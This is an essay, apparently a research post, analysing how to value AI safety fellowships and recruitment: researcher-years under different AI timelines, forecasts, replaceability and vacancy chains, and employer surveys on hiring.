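A fellowship's estimated impact can depend greatly on whether it is measured in people or researcher-years. Suppose an applicant has a 95% chance of entering the field immediately with a fellowship, and a 90% chance of entering a year later without it. The fellowship adds 0.05 of a person in expectation, but over the next four years it adds 0.95 × 4 − 0.90 × 3 = 1.1 expected researcher-years.

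### The same career with four years left

In the earlier ten-year example, a graduate had an 80% chance of entering the field immediately if she did a fellowship, and a 50% chance of entering two years later if she did not. Now suppose her work can make a difference for only four years. After that, AI systems might do safety research better than people, or a catastrophe might have happened. Her expected contribution is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 researcher-years with the fellowship and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 without it.

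| Researcher-years | Ten years left | Four years left |
|---|---|---|
| **With the fellowship** | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **Without it** | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| **Gain** | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| **Part due to earlier entry** | 1.6 (40%) | 1.6 (73%) |
| **Part due to extra entry** | 2.4 (60%) | 0.6 (27%) |

The fellowship is worth a little over half as much when time is short. If her place costs $100,000, the cost of each researcher-year rises from $25,000 to about $45,000. A funder who expects powerful AI soon should therefore be less willing to pay for recruitment and more willing to pay people who can already do the work.

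But the value of earlier entry has not fallen, while the value of extra entry has fallen by three-quarters. Finding that most participants would have come anyway is therefore less damaging, as long as they would have come late. These figures split the value by calendar year. Splitting it by person gives earlier entry a smaller share, but that share also rises, from 25% to 45%.

### When a saved year is worth little

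This calculation assumes the graduate is fully useful from her first day, but few newcomers are. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one reply notes that a PhD student's early years are less productive than the last.

A recruit who starts a year sooner gets through her beginner's years a year sooner, so the field gains a year of experienced work rather than beginner's work before time runs out. Suppose she is certain to enter and contributes nothing for her first three years. If ten years are left, starting now instead of a year from now gives the field seven useful years instead of six. If four years are left, it gives one instead of none. If only three are left, starting sooner adds nothing, because she will still be learning when they end.

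Most people learn more gradually. Suppose a recruit's work is worth 0.2 of an experienced researcher's in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 1 after that. The graduate's fellowship then adds 3.55 researcher-years over ten years instead of 4.0, and 1.65 over four years instead of 2.2. If only one year is left, it adds 0.16 instead of 0.8.

The value of recruiting students depends especially on how much time is left. In the Center for AI Safety's model, someone about to start their third year of university finishes a PhD in about eight years. A student recruited by a university group at that stage now would therefore become a trained scientist in about 2034.

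Programmes can also save time by cutting training short, but people then miss what they would have learned. Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD before doing MATS. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job.

Suppose someone is certain to enter the field and can either start now and stay at 0.7 of full productivity, or train for two more years and then work at full productivity. Over four years, starting now gives 2.8 researcher-years and waiting gives 2.0. Over ten years, starting now gives 7.0 and waiting gives 8.0. The break-even point is 6.7 years, so a fellowship that persuades this person to skip the training helps the field if less time than that remains, and otherwise harms it. If skipping the training lowers their productivity by only a tenth,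 starting now is better over any period shorter than 20 years.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, such as a PhD. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after they accounted for uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive.

### Does work matter more now or later?

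Even if there is plenty of time, a researcher-year in 2027 may not be worth the same as one in 2035. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that direct research is usually worth more when done later. Because of what he called nearsightedness, someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

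Other work is worth more if it happens sooner. It is better to correct a field's direction early, and training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Movement building can compound, and Ord thought an hour of it done early could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it helps to start early, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as later research, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

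When Ord wrote this, surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so much of the later period for which Ord wanted to save direct research has arrived. Growth also has less time to compound. Suppose a year spent recruiting brings in one person who would never otherwise have come, and who starts two years from now. That person contributes eight researcher-years if ten years are left, two if four are left and none if two are left. Spending the year on research instead contributes one researcher-year in each case.

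The Center for AI Safety's model values research 20% less for each year it is delayed, mainly because early researchers have more influence on a field, since one more person matters more among three than among 300. The Center thinks even 30% is plausible. It also acknowledges the opposite view, that the best safety work will need more advanced AI models to study, and shows what happens if research becomes 20% more valuable each year. One research year today is worth about six research years done eight years from now if value falls by 20% a year, but only 0.23 if it rises by 20%.

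In the ten-year example, valuing each year 20% less than the one before cuts the fellowship's gain from 4.0 to 2.2 researcher-years, with 64% of it due to earlier entry. This is close to the result with four years left. Valuing each year 20% more than the one before raises the gain to 8.9, with only 20% due to earlier entry. So two people who agree about when powerful AI will arrive and what the fellowship does for the graduate could still disagree fourfold about its value.

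### What forecasters expect

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, so it would not immediately replace all safety staff. But OpenAI points out that it could also do safety research. It might be able to do a junior recruit's work before a senior colleague's.

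The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. That shift is longer than the time many programmes could claim to save. In a later update, another of the group's forecasters gave a 60% chance of reaching this point by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

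Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much broader milestone, an AI system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

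The gap of about 20 years is partly due to differences in the questions asked, but recent evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. It expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

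In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule was to assume that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months. If the same rule held for OpenAI's aim of building an automated researcher, which was 18 months away when OpenAI published the report, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. We can't tell from 18 months of forecasts what will happen by 2047, but the results are a reason to take the earlier dates seriously.

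The table below applies some of these dates to the graduate, assuming that she could start in January 2027 and work for up to 20 years, and that her work stops mattering on the date shown. The last column uses the gradual learning described above.

| When her work stops mattering | Gain if useful at once | Share due to earlier entry | Gain if she learns gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End of March 2028** | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 |
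| **January 2030** | 1.9 | 84% | 1.1 |
| **January 2038** | 4.3 | 37% | 3.9 |
| **January 2047** | 7.0 | 23% | 6.6 |

The gain from earlier entry varies sevenfold across these arrival dates for powerful AI if the recruit is useful immediately, and about 25-fold if she has to learn first. The value of a programme that trains complete beginners therefore depends much more on powerful AI arriving late than the value of one that places experienced engineers.

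Readers don't have to pick a single row of the table. Ord recommends planning for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI and gives an 80% interval of three to 100 years. Ord also estimates a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Using a single median date can badly distort an estimate of a programme's value. Suppose there is an equal chance that 1, 2, 4, 10 or 20 years are left. Using the median of four years gives a gain of 2.2 researcher-years, 73% of it from earlier entry. Averaging over all five timelines gives a gain of 3.1 researcher-years, only 46% of it from earlier entry, because most of the value of extra entry comes from the longer timelines.

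A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should still focus on short timelines. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also think that work aimed at an early arrival has more influence, partly because the risk is greater and fewer people are working on it. If we count a researcher-year twice in the three shortest timelines, earlier entry contributes 55% of the total, so a programme focused only on speed would still miss almost half of the value it could add.

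### How many months do programmes save?

The answers to MATS's 2024 survey about publications allow a rough estimate. Suppose the 10% of alumni who reported saving more than six months saved nine on average, the 14% who reported one to six months saved three and a half, and everyone else saved nothing. The average saving is then about 1.4 months. If MATS brought every fellow's career forward by that much and did nothing else, a cohort of 100 would gain about 12 researcher-years.

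That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out publications that would never have happened without MATS. Publications are also a poor guide to careers. At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours most often assumed it had brought changes of plan forward by 0.5 to 4 years. Because estimates range from weeks to years, the number of months saved is one of the least certain parts of the calculation.

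People who work in the field often wish they had found it sooner. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked them when it would have been best to hear about effective altruism or related ideas. The average answer was about age 16, but they had typically first heard of these ideas at about 20. Many said knowing sooner would have changed what they studied. Only about 3% wished they had heard later.

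Rose took this as meaningful evidence for outreach to high schools, even allowing for respondents who might want to seem to have always been sympathetic. But people who hear about the ideas four years sooner won't necessarily start work four years sooner. A 16-year-old who hears about AI safety now will probably finish a first degree in about 2032. Reaching that person could be very valuable if powerful AI arrives in 2047, but worth almost nothing if it arrives in 2030.

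### Measuring the time to a first job

Thomas-Walters told Kidd that MATS's focus on speed might make the programme easier to evaluate, because the date of someone's first job is usually public. An evaluator could take the fellows and the waiting list from one round, start the clock for everyone on the day of the admission decision, and look up who was working full time in the field in each later month. The results might look like this:

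| Months since the decision | Fellows in the field | Waiting list in the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–6** | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| **7–12** | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| **13–18** | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| **19–24** | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Each point of the gap is worth 1% of six months' work per fellow. The gaps add up to 50 points, so the fellowship added an average of three months' work per fellow over two years. An evaluator who checked only the last six months would see a gap of 5 points and miss most of the benefit. The shrinking gap suggests that the fellowship mainly brought people in sooner, though some people on the waiting list may have needed another programme to catch up.

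Comparing average waiting times only among people who found jobs can make a helpful fellowship seem to slow people down. Suppose five of ten people on a waiting list find jobs after six months and the others never do. Among ten fellows, five find jobs after four months and three more after 20 months. The fellowship sped up five people and brought in three more, but the average wait among those who found jobs is ten months for fellows and six for the waiting list.

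The clock should start on the decision date, because starting it when fellows finish would leave out the months they spend on the fellowship. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether research done during the fellowship counts as work in the field. Some people will still be looking for a job when the study ends. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can still use the data collected on them up to that point.

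A first job is only a rough sign that someone has become useful. An evaluator could also record when each person first led a research project or supervised someone else, and check whether the fellows did either sooner too.

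## The replaceability argument in career choice

A recruit who would not have entered AI safety without help still adds little to the field if someone equally good would otherwise have filled every job she takes. Career advisers have debated this problem since the early 2010s, mostly to help people choose between jobs. A common example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had never gone into medicine, another surgeon would have done most of them, so her career has saved far fewer than 100 lives.

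The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used this reasoning to support "earning to give", taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saves nine, hiring Sophie saves only one more. If she instead earns $150,000 a year and donates two-thirds of it, nearly all of her donations are extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have kept the money.

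MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two, because he assumed that half of the charity work would happen anyway. Another factor of two comes from paying for two charity workers instead of being one, and a factor of ten from choosing a better charity.

The same argument served as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours' early post *The replaceability effect* assumes for the sake of argument that investment banking does harm. It argues that turning down a banking job prevents little of that harm because another applicant will take the job, and that this person will probably give away much less. The post also mentions that an applicant who is rejected would take a different job from someone else, and so on down a chain, but it leaves the chain out of its analysis,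 arguing that banking is too competitive for it to matter much.

### Following the displaced candidate

The chain of replacements matters more than that. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had already named it the "Iteration Effect" in his 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, and argued for adding up the change at every step. But the simpler comparison between a worker and the next in line spread much further.

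In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, considered what happens to the person displaced when someone else takes a job. That person takes another job and displaces a third, and each step shifts wages and hiring a little. Nobody can trace all the steps, so Christiano tentatively suggested looking at the labour market as a whole. If the market uses workers fairly efficiently, a new worker adds about as much as the most rewarded work that people with those skills were not yet doing, whichever job the new worker takes. On this view, an extra worker adds more than the simple replaceability argument allows, and the choice between jobs matters less than it seems to.

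Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objected to the idea that a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it. He argued that some employers hire everyone who is good enough, so a new employee doesn't take anyone else's place. His example was Jane Street, the trading firm that offered Neel Nanda a job. Other employers, he argued, hire slightly more people when more applicants push pay down. He also thought hiring was too opaque for anyone to work out cleanly what would have happened otherwise.

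Christiano agreed in the comments that many people who invoked replaceability made their analysis worse by doing so, but doubted that firms like Jane Street are an exception. A firm has to set its hiring standard somewhere, and as more people go into trading, each adds less profit, so firms gradually raise that standard and turn away someone they would once have hired. Todd, also in the comments, estimated that one more person seeking a type of job creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of an extra job.

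### The retreat of 2015

Todd's July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, gives three reasons why people may have nearly as much impact as they appear to. The employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary and leave the post empty. The top candidate may be much better than the second. And the person who would otherwise have taken the job can now do good somewhere else.

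Todd still thought the basic argument was sound, since a worker's true impact is usually smaller than it looks. But people had been treating a smaller impact as a negligible one. If a job does a great deal of good and half of it would have happened anyway, the other half is still a great deal. The same goes for harm. Todd still considered replaceability a reason for earning to give, though a fairly weak one.

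The article ends with an apology from Todd, who wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact is typically near zero, had been slow to correct the misunderstanding, and may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) describes an actual case, a search for a researcher in which several candidates said they were afraid of being replaceable and did not join.

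Rob Wiblin took the job, and 80,000 Hours thought he was probably better at it than the other candidates would have been. By the simple argument, those candidates were right to withdraw. But Wiblin had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague took over that role half-time and had less time for the Global Priorities Project, which then had to look for its own executive director. Hiring one of the other candidates would have spared both organisations a change of leadership, unless that candidate left a similar gap elsewhere.

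Five years later, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discussed a fuller method for quantifying replaceability. Todd divides a worker's actual impact by their apparent impact. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but really adds 10 has a "replaceability factor" of 10%. Confusingly, a lower factor means a more replaceable person.

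Four things determine the factor. The first is diminishing returns. With around 100,000 doctors in the UK, one more will mostly treat less urgent cases. The second is supply and demand. An extra willing worker lowers pay a little, and employers respond by creating part of a job. Todd guessed that this halves a worker's impact on average. The third is that pay may not track ability, so an exceptional surgeon on a standard salary can add much more than the market calculation implies. The fourth is what the displaced person goes on to do.

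Todd advised job-seekers mostly to ignore replaceability and focus on the quality of the organisation and their fit for the job, since those differences are larger and easier to judge. That is sensible advice for someone comparing two similar posts. But a funder who wants to know how much work a fellowship adds to the field can't ignore replaceability, because a factor of two there changes the estimate by the same factor.

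### Three people and three posts

Suppose AI safety has three equally important posts. Ravi's work is worth 9 units a year to the field in any of them, and Chloe's is worth 8. Ravi holds the first post, Chloe holds the second, and nobody suitable can be found for the third. A programme then recruits Ana, whose work is worth 10. She takes the first post from Ravi, Ravi takes the second from Chloe, and Chloe fills the third.

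| | Without Ana | With Ana | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First post** | Ravi, 9 | Ana, 10 | 1 |
| **Second post** | Chloe, 8 | Ravi, 9 | 1 |
| **Third post** | Empty, 0 | Chloe, 8 | 8 |
| **Field as a whole** | 17 | 27 | 10 |

The field gains 10 units from Ana, exactly what she produces herself. Most of that gain appears in a post she may never have applied for, so anyone who compares her only with Ravi will conclude that she adds 1 unit.

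Now suppose that without Chloe, the third post would have gone to Dan, whose work is worth 7, instead of staying empty. Chloe displaces him and he leaves the field. The last step then adds 1 unit instead of 8, and the total gain falls from 10 to 3. Ana's employer would see no difference between the two cases, because the same two people top its shortlist in both.

The chain works only if each person can do the next job. If the empty post needs an experienced manager and Chloe is a junior researcher, she will not fill it. Delay also reduces the gain. If Chloe takes six months to find the third post, it gains 4 units in the first year instead of 8.

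### Four ways of counting

There are at least four ways to count what a worker adds. When Dan would have filled the third post, they give these answers for Ana:

| What to count | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The value she produces** | 10 | 10 |
| **Her value minus the next person's** | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| **Her value minus the weakest entrant's** | 10 − 7 | 3 |
| **The whole difference to the world** | 27 − 24 | 3, plus anything useful Dan does next |

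The last is right in principle, but calculating it requires knowing where everyone would have worked. The third is a shortcut from baseball, where statisticians rate a player by how many more games a team wins with him than with the substitute it would have called up. The shortcut works here because the numbers for the people in the middle cancel out: (10 − 9) + (9 − 8) + (8 − 7) = 10 − 7.

A hockey team can go wrong by using the second method. Suppose its best left winger is nearly a star and its worst is a liability, while its right wingers are all decent but not outstanding. A new star right winger would be a bigger improvement over the player whose place he took. But a new star left winger might help the team more, because the other left wingers would each move down one place and the worst would drop out.

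The shortcut is less accurate when posts differ in importance. If Ana's post matters three times as much as the third, and the second matters twice as much as the third, the total difference across the three posts is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units. Subtracting Dan's work from Ana's in the top post gives 3 × (10 − 7) = 9, which is too high because Dan would never have held that post. Even when the posts are equally important, there is no substitute's work to subtract if the third post would have been empty. An evaluator who subtracted Chloe's work because she was the weakest person in the field would then get 2 instead of 10.

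A computer simulation has compared how the four methods choose between two fields. It gave each field a set of people of varying ability and a smaller set of jobs, some of which let people achieve more than others. The ablest people got the best jobs, and those without jobs contributed nothing. The simulation then picked one employed person at random from each field, treated them as the same job-seeker's two options, and recorded which field each method preferred. These are the shares of 10,000 runs in which each method chose field A:

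| How field A differs from field B | Value produced | Minus next person's | Minus weakest entrant's | Whole difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten times as many people and jobs** | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| **Abler people** | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **Ten people per job instead of two** | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

In the first row, the two fields are equally good, so a sound method should choose each about half the time. Comparing a person only with the next one chose the larger field just 26% of the time, while the full accounting chose it 49% of the time. The gap between one person and the next tends to be wider in a field of 100 people than in a field of 1,000, which makes everyone in the smaller field look harder to replace. That gap hardly matters in the full accounting, which includes everyone below moving up a place.

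These results are less conclusive than they look. The published percentages do not show how often the methods agreed, and two methods could each choose field A half the time yet disagree in many runs. The simulation also always had more people than jobs, so every chain ended with someone like Dan rather than an empty post. Its creator gave only a 15% chance that people would do noticeably more good by using the weakest-entrant method.

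### When the displaced person wants something else

A banker displaced by an altruist will probably take another well-paid job and give little away, so an evaluator can ignore what he does next. But in AI safety, the runner-up for a job often shares the goals of the person hired. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The next-best candidate then goes to a second charity, and the developer that charity would have hired goes to a third, where he replaces someone barely qualified. All three charities do better, even if the first two candidates were almost equally good.

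For the same reason, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends giving people credit for the resources they free up. This credit matters most when someone is highly replaceable. If a perfect substitute would have taken Ana's job, she adds nothing there but frees someone equally good to work elsewhere. She adds all of her own work if nobody else would have taken the job, but then she frees nobody. Todd made this point in the 2020 interview, and his interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that if there are only 100 good jobs and 101 people who could do them, the person left over has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this makes everyone more replaceable, though the person left over could at least earn money and donate some of it.

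Even if the candidates share values, Ana's estimated contribution also depends on how much the person estimating it values each cause. Suppose the empty third post is at an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. Someone who thinks this work is half as valuable as AI safety would count Chloe's 8 units there as 4, and Ana's total contribution would fall from 10 to 6. Someone who cares only about AI safety would put the total at 2.

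The discount has a large effect here because it applies to the end of the chain, where most of the gain is. Longer chains are affected more, since each person displaced is somewhat less likely to share the first person's priorities. Jobs at organisations that serve many causes are affected most. A general career-advice charity might have one finalist who wants to work on AI and another who wants to work on farm animals. If the first takes the job, the second may go to an animal charity, which is good for someone who values both causes but does not help AI safety.

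### What changes for the recruiter

Suppose Ana already works in AI safety and is choosing between the first and second posts, and Ravi will take whichever she leaves. If both posts suit both people equally, the field gets 10 + 9 = 19 units either way, so her choice makes no difference. A recruiter faces a different question, because without the programme Ana would not be in the field at all. Comparing her with Ravi does not show the effect of her choice of post or of her recruitment.

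The job-seeker's choice matters when people have different strengths. Suppose Ana would produce 10 units as a researcher or 9 as a manager, and Ravi would produce 9 as a researcher but only 4 as a manager. Ana is better at research, but the field gets 18 units if she manages and Ravi does research, and only 14 if they swap. This is why 80,000 Hours came to recommend that people look for their comparative advantage, the job where they are strongest relative to others who might do it. An adviser can therefore add a good deal of value without recruiting anyone, by moving people between roles.

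Hiring someone from another safety organisation leaves a vacancy there, which can set off a chain of further hires. When 80,000 Hours hired Wiblin, a vacancy passed down the line in this way. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) finds that hiring to replace people who quit is central to how workplaces change across the economy. A headhunter who moves ten people between safety organisations could report ten placements but leave ten vacancies, whereas a programme that brings in ten outsiders displaces ten other candidates, who then look for jobs elsewhere.

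For a recruiter, the arithmetic reduces to a simple rule if all posts matter equally:

gain to the field = the recruit's work − the work of the last person squeezed out + whatever that person still does for the field

A recruit who displaces nobody gives the field a full extra worker, but otherwise the gain depends on how much better the recruit is than the person displaced. If Ana's work is worth 10 units and she displaces Dan, whose work would have been worth 7, she adds 3 units. A recruit whose work was worth 7.2 would add only 0.2. If Dan carried on with independent research worth 2 units, Ana's contribution would rise from 3 to 5.

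#### How many new jobs does one more candidate create?

Whether anyone is squeezed out depends partly on how employers respond. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs come into being, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for a particular type of job. In the textbook model of a labour market, the answer is:

extra jobs = *d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

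Here *d* measures how strongly employers change how many people they hire when pay changes, and *s* measures how strongly workers enter or leave. If the two are equal, one more worker creates half a job. If employers respond four times as strongly as workers, one more worker creates 0.8 of a job.

An additional applicant often changes nothing, but sometimes leads an employer to add a post. If that happens for one applicant in two, each applicant creates half a job on average.

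The answer is near zero where the number of jobs is fixed, as with barristers in Britain, and probably below a half in banking or consulting, where people can easily move to other industries. It may be between a half and one in charities, because people who badly want to do this work will accept lower pay instead of leaving. It is close to one at a specialised employer that cannot find enough people who meet its standard. These are judgements based on the model, since economists have seldom measured *s* and *d* for a single industry.

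If the chain of moves is as likely to displace Dan as to end in an empty or newly created post, Ana adds on average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 units. That is well short of a full extra worker but far more than the 1 unit she appears to add when compared with Ravi.

Some experimental evidence suggests that extra candidates can fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports a trial in an online labour market, where some employers with technical vacancies received suggestions of workers to approach. They filled 20% more of their vacancies than employers who received none, with no sign that they hired fewer people who had not been recommended. The most useful finding for recruiters is that the suggestions helped most where few people were likely to apply, which implies that candidates are worth more to employers who have few of them.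 But the workers were already in that market, so some may have turned down other jobs to take these.

#### The first recruit and the hundredth

One job-seeker barely changes the job market, but a large programme can fill the vacancies that made its first recruits valuable. Suppose 30 posts are empty and a programme brings in 100 people who are about as good as the existing candidates. The first 30 each add a full worker, but the other 70 add almost nothing unless employers create more posts or the remaining recruits find useful work elsewhere. The average gain is 0.3 of a worker per recruit, while the gain from recruiting one more person is close to zero.

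Recruits who start organisations are an exception, because they create new jobs. If Ana starts a group that hires two people who would otherwise have left the field, she adds their work as well as her own. This assumes her group's funding would not have paid for similar jobs elsewhere.

The simple formula for the value of a placement, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*), needs correcting because *r* accounts only for the next-best candidate. Ravi would have produced nine-tenths of what Ana does, so if there was an even chance that she would have come anyway, the formula gives her placement a value of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of a career. The evaluator should replace 1 − *r* with the gain to the whole field, divided by what the recruit produces. That gives 0.5 of a career if the third post would have been empty and 0.15 if Dan would have filled it. To judge which is closer to the truth, the evaluator needs to find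 out which vacancies stay open and what happens to candidates who get none of the jobs.

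## Whether AI safety jobs would have been filled equally well

Employers and potential applicants often disagree about how easily a top candidate can be replaced. Someone who hears that 300 people have applied for a post may see no point in applying, assuming that at least one of them is just as good. But some employers told 80,000 Hours that losing their first choice was a serious setback and sometimes led them to leave the post empty. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* describes a 2019 spreadsheet model that shows how either side could be right.

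The model draws applicants at random and compares the best with the second best. If ability is spread like height (a normal distribution), most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. The gap between the top two shrinks quickly as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is spread more like income (a log-normal distribution), a few people are far ahead of the rest. A larger pool is more likely to contain one of them, so the gap can grow.

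Suppose a middling worker produces 1 unit a year in either of two jobs. In the first, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the second, output is log-normal, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The top two applicants would typically look like this:

| Applicants | First job: best and second | Second as share of best | Second job: best and second | Second as share of best |
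|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.31 and 1.20 | 92% | 4.7 and 2.7 | 58% |
| **100** | 1.50 and 1.43 | 95% | 12.3 and 8.6 | 70% |
| **1,000** | 1.65 and 1.59 | 96% | 25.6 and 19.2 | 75% |

In the second job, the gap grows from about 2 units to more than 6. 80,000 Hours concludes that a crowded hiring round can make the top candidate less replaceable, which is right if we count units of work. But the runner-up's share of the winner's output also rises, from 58% to 75%, and an evaluator needs that share to work out what fraction of a placement's output is extra. The gap also doesn't always grow. With a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 1, it stays about the same however many people apply.

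The table also shows how much one more applicant is worth. The hundredth applicant has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and if she is, the employer gains the gap between her and the second best. By this reasoning, the thousandth applicant is worth about a twelfth as much as the hundredth in the first job, and about a sixth as much in the second. Ability would have to be far more unequal than in this example for the thousandth to be almost as useful as the hundredth, as 80,000 Hours suggests could be the case.

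One employer, which was hiring ten people at once, told 80,000 Hours that it had plenty of similar candidates and found it hard to choose between them. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, so the employer's experience fits either distribution.

Nobody knows which distribution describes AI safety research. 80,000 Hours cites some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspects that output in creative research is much more unequal. Citation counts look very unequal, though they probably exaggerate the differences between researchers. Applicants for any one post are also more alike than the whole population, because people who would be very bad at the job don't apply and overqualified people look for more senior posts.

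### What employers say about their second choice

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* reports answers from 25 people at a meeting for decision-makers in effective altruism organisations. They said how much money their organisation would need to receive to make up for hiring its second choice instead of its first in a typical hiring round, and how much to make up for leaving the post empty.

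| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice over second, median** | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| **First choice over second, mean** | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| **Filling the post over leaving it empty, mean** | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The figures in the first two rows are large, but those in the last row are much larger. Going by the means, the second choice would supply about two-thirds of the value of the first. The typical respondent valued filling a junior post at five times the difference in value between the top two candidates, and a senior post at four times, which puts the second choice at 80% and 75% of the first. So even on employers' own figures, an employer that lost its first choice and hired its second would still get most of the value.

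Without the first-choice candidate, a junior post might not have been filled at all. The median value respondents placed on their second choice for a junior post was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be close to the full cost of employing someone. If so, employers would often do as well to hire nobody. This assumes that respondents had not already subtracted the salary, and the question didn't say whether they should.

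The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who has worked on its hiring for more than six years, could not remember a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The recruiter guessed that the first choice might be twice as impactful as the second. In many rounds the gap was so large that the Centre hired nobody and the work did not happen. By contrast, someone who hires mostly operations staff elsewhere said they usually ended up with several good candidates for a non-senior post and made "a pretty arbitrary choice".

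These answers are better evidence of what employers believe than of how replaceable their staff are. Respondents had 30 minutes for a long list of difficult questions, and several said they felt rushed. Their valuations typically ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. They also had some reason to give high valuations, since an organisation looks better if its staff are hard to replace. They mostly worked on building the effective altruism movement, so someone choosing between two engineers at an AI safety laboratory might answer quite differently.

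### How much of the gap is real

Hiring rounds measure ability with error, and the top-ranked candidate has usually been lucky as well as talented. The gap between the top two candidates therefore looks larger to the employer than it is. When 80,000 Hours added errors to its model, with assessments typically ranging from 0.4 to 2.2 times a person's true productivity, this gap shrank.

The gap between the top two applicants' scores can be much larger than the expected gap in their performance. Suppose 100 people apply, ability is normally distributed, and assessments explain a quarter of the variation in later performance. MATS found about that much when it compared fellows' applications with their mentors' ratings. The top two scores will typically be 0.36 standard deviations apart, but the expected difference in performance is half that. The second choice would do better work than the first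 about 44% of the time.

Employers rarely find out whether their second choice would have done the job as well, because they only see the first choice at work. They could learn something from hiring rounds in which the first choice turned the job down and the second was hired. An organisation with a few dozen such cases could compare how well these people did with how well its first choices did, using reviews by managers who don't know who was which.

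The recruiter's unfilled posts still matter even if employers' judgments are noisy. If an employer wrongly believes that nobody on the shortlist is good enough, the post stays empty. A recruit who could have persuaded that employer to hire would have added a full worker, even if some of the rejected candidates were just as able.

### Short of people or short of places?

If a field is short of people, meaning that employers have the money and supervisors to hire but cannot find anyone suitable, one more suitable recruit fills a post that would have stayed empty. If the field is short of places because suitable candidates outnumber posts, the recruit takes a post that another candidate would have filled.

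AI safety seems to have too few jobs for junior researchers, though it lacks people for several other roles. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about as many as now work full time in the field, by the most recent rough counts. Some will be doing their second or third fellowship, and others will return to a degree, but the number looking for a first job must still be far larger than the number of junior jobs.

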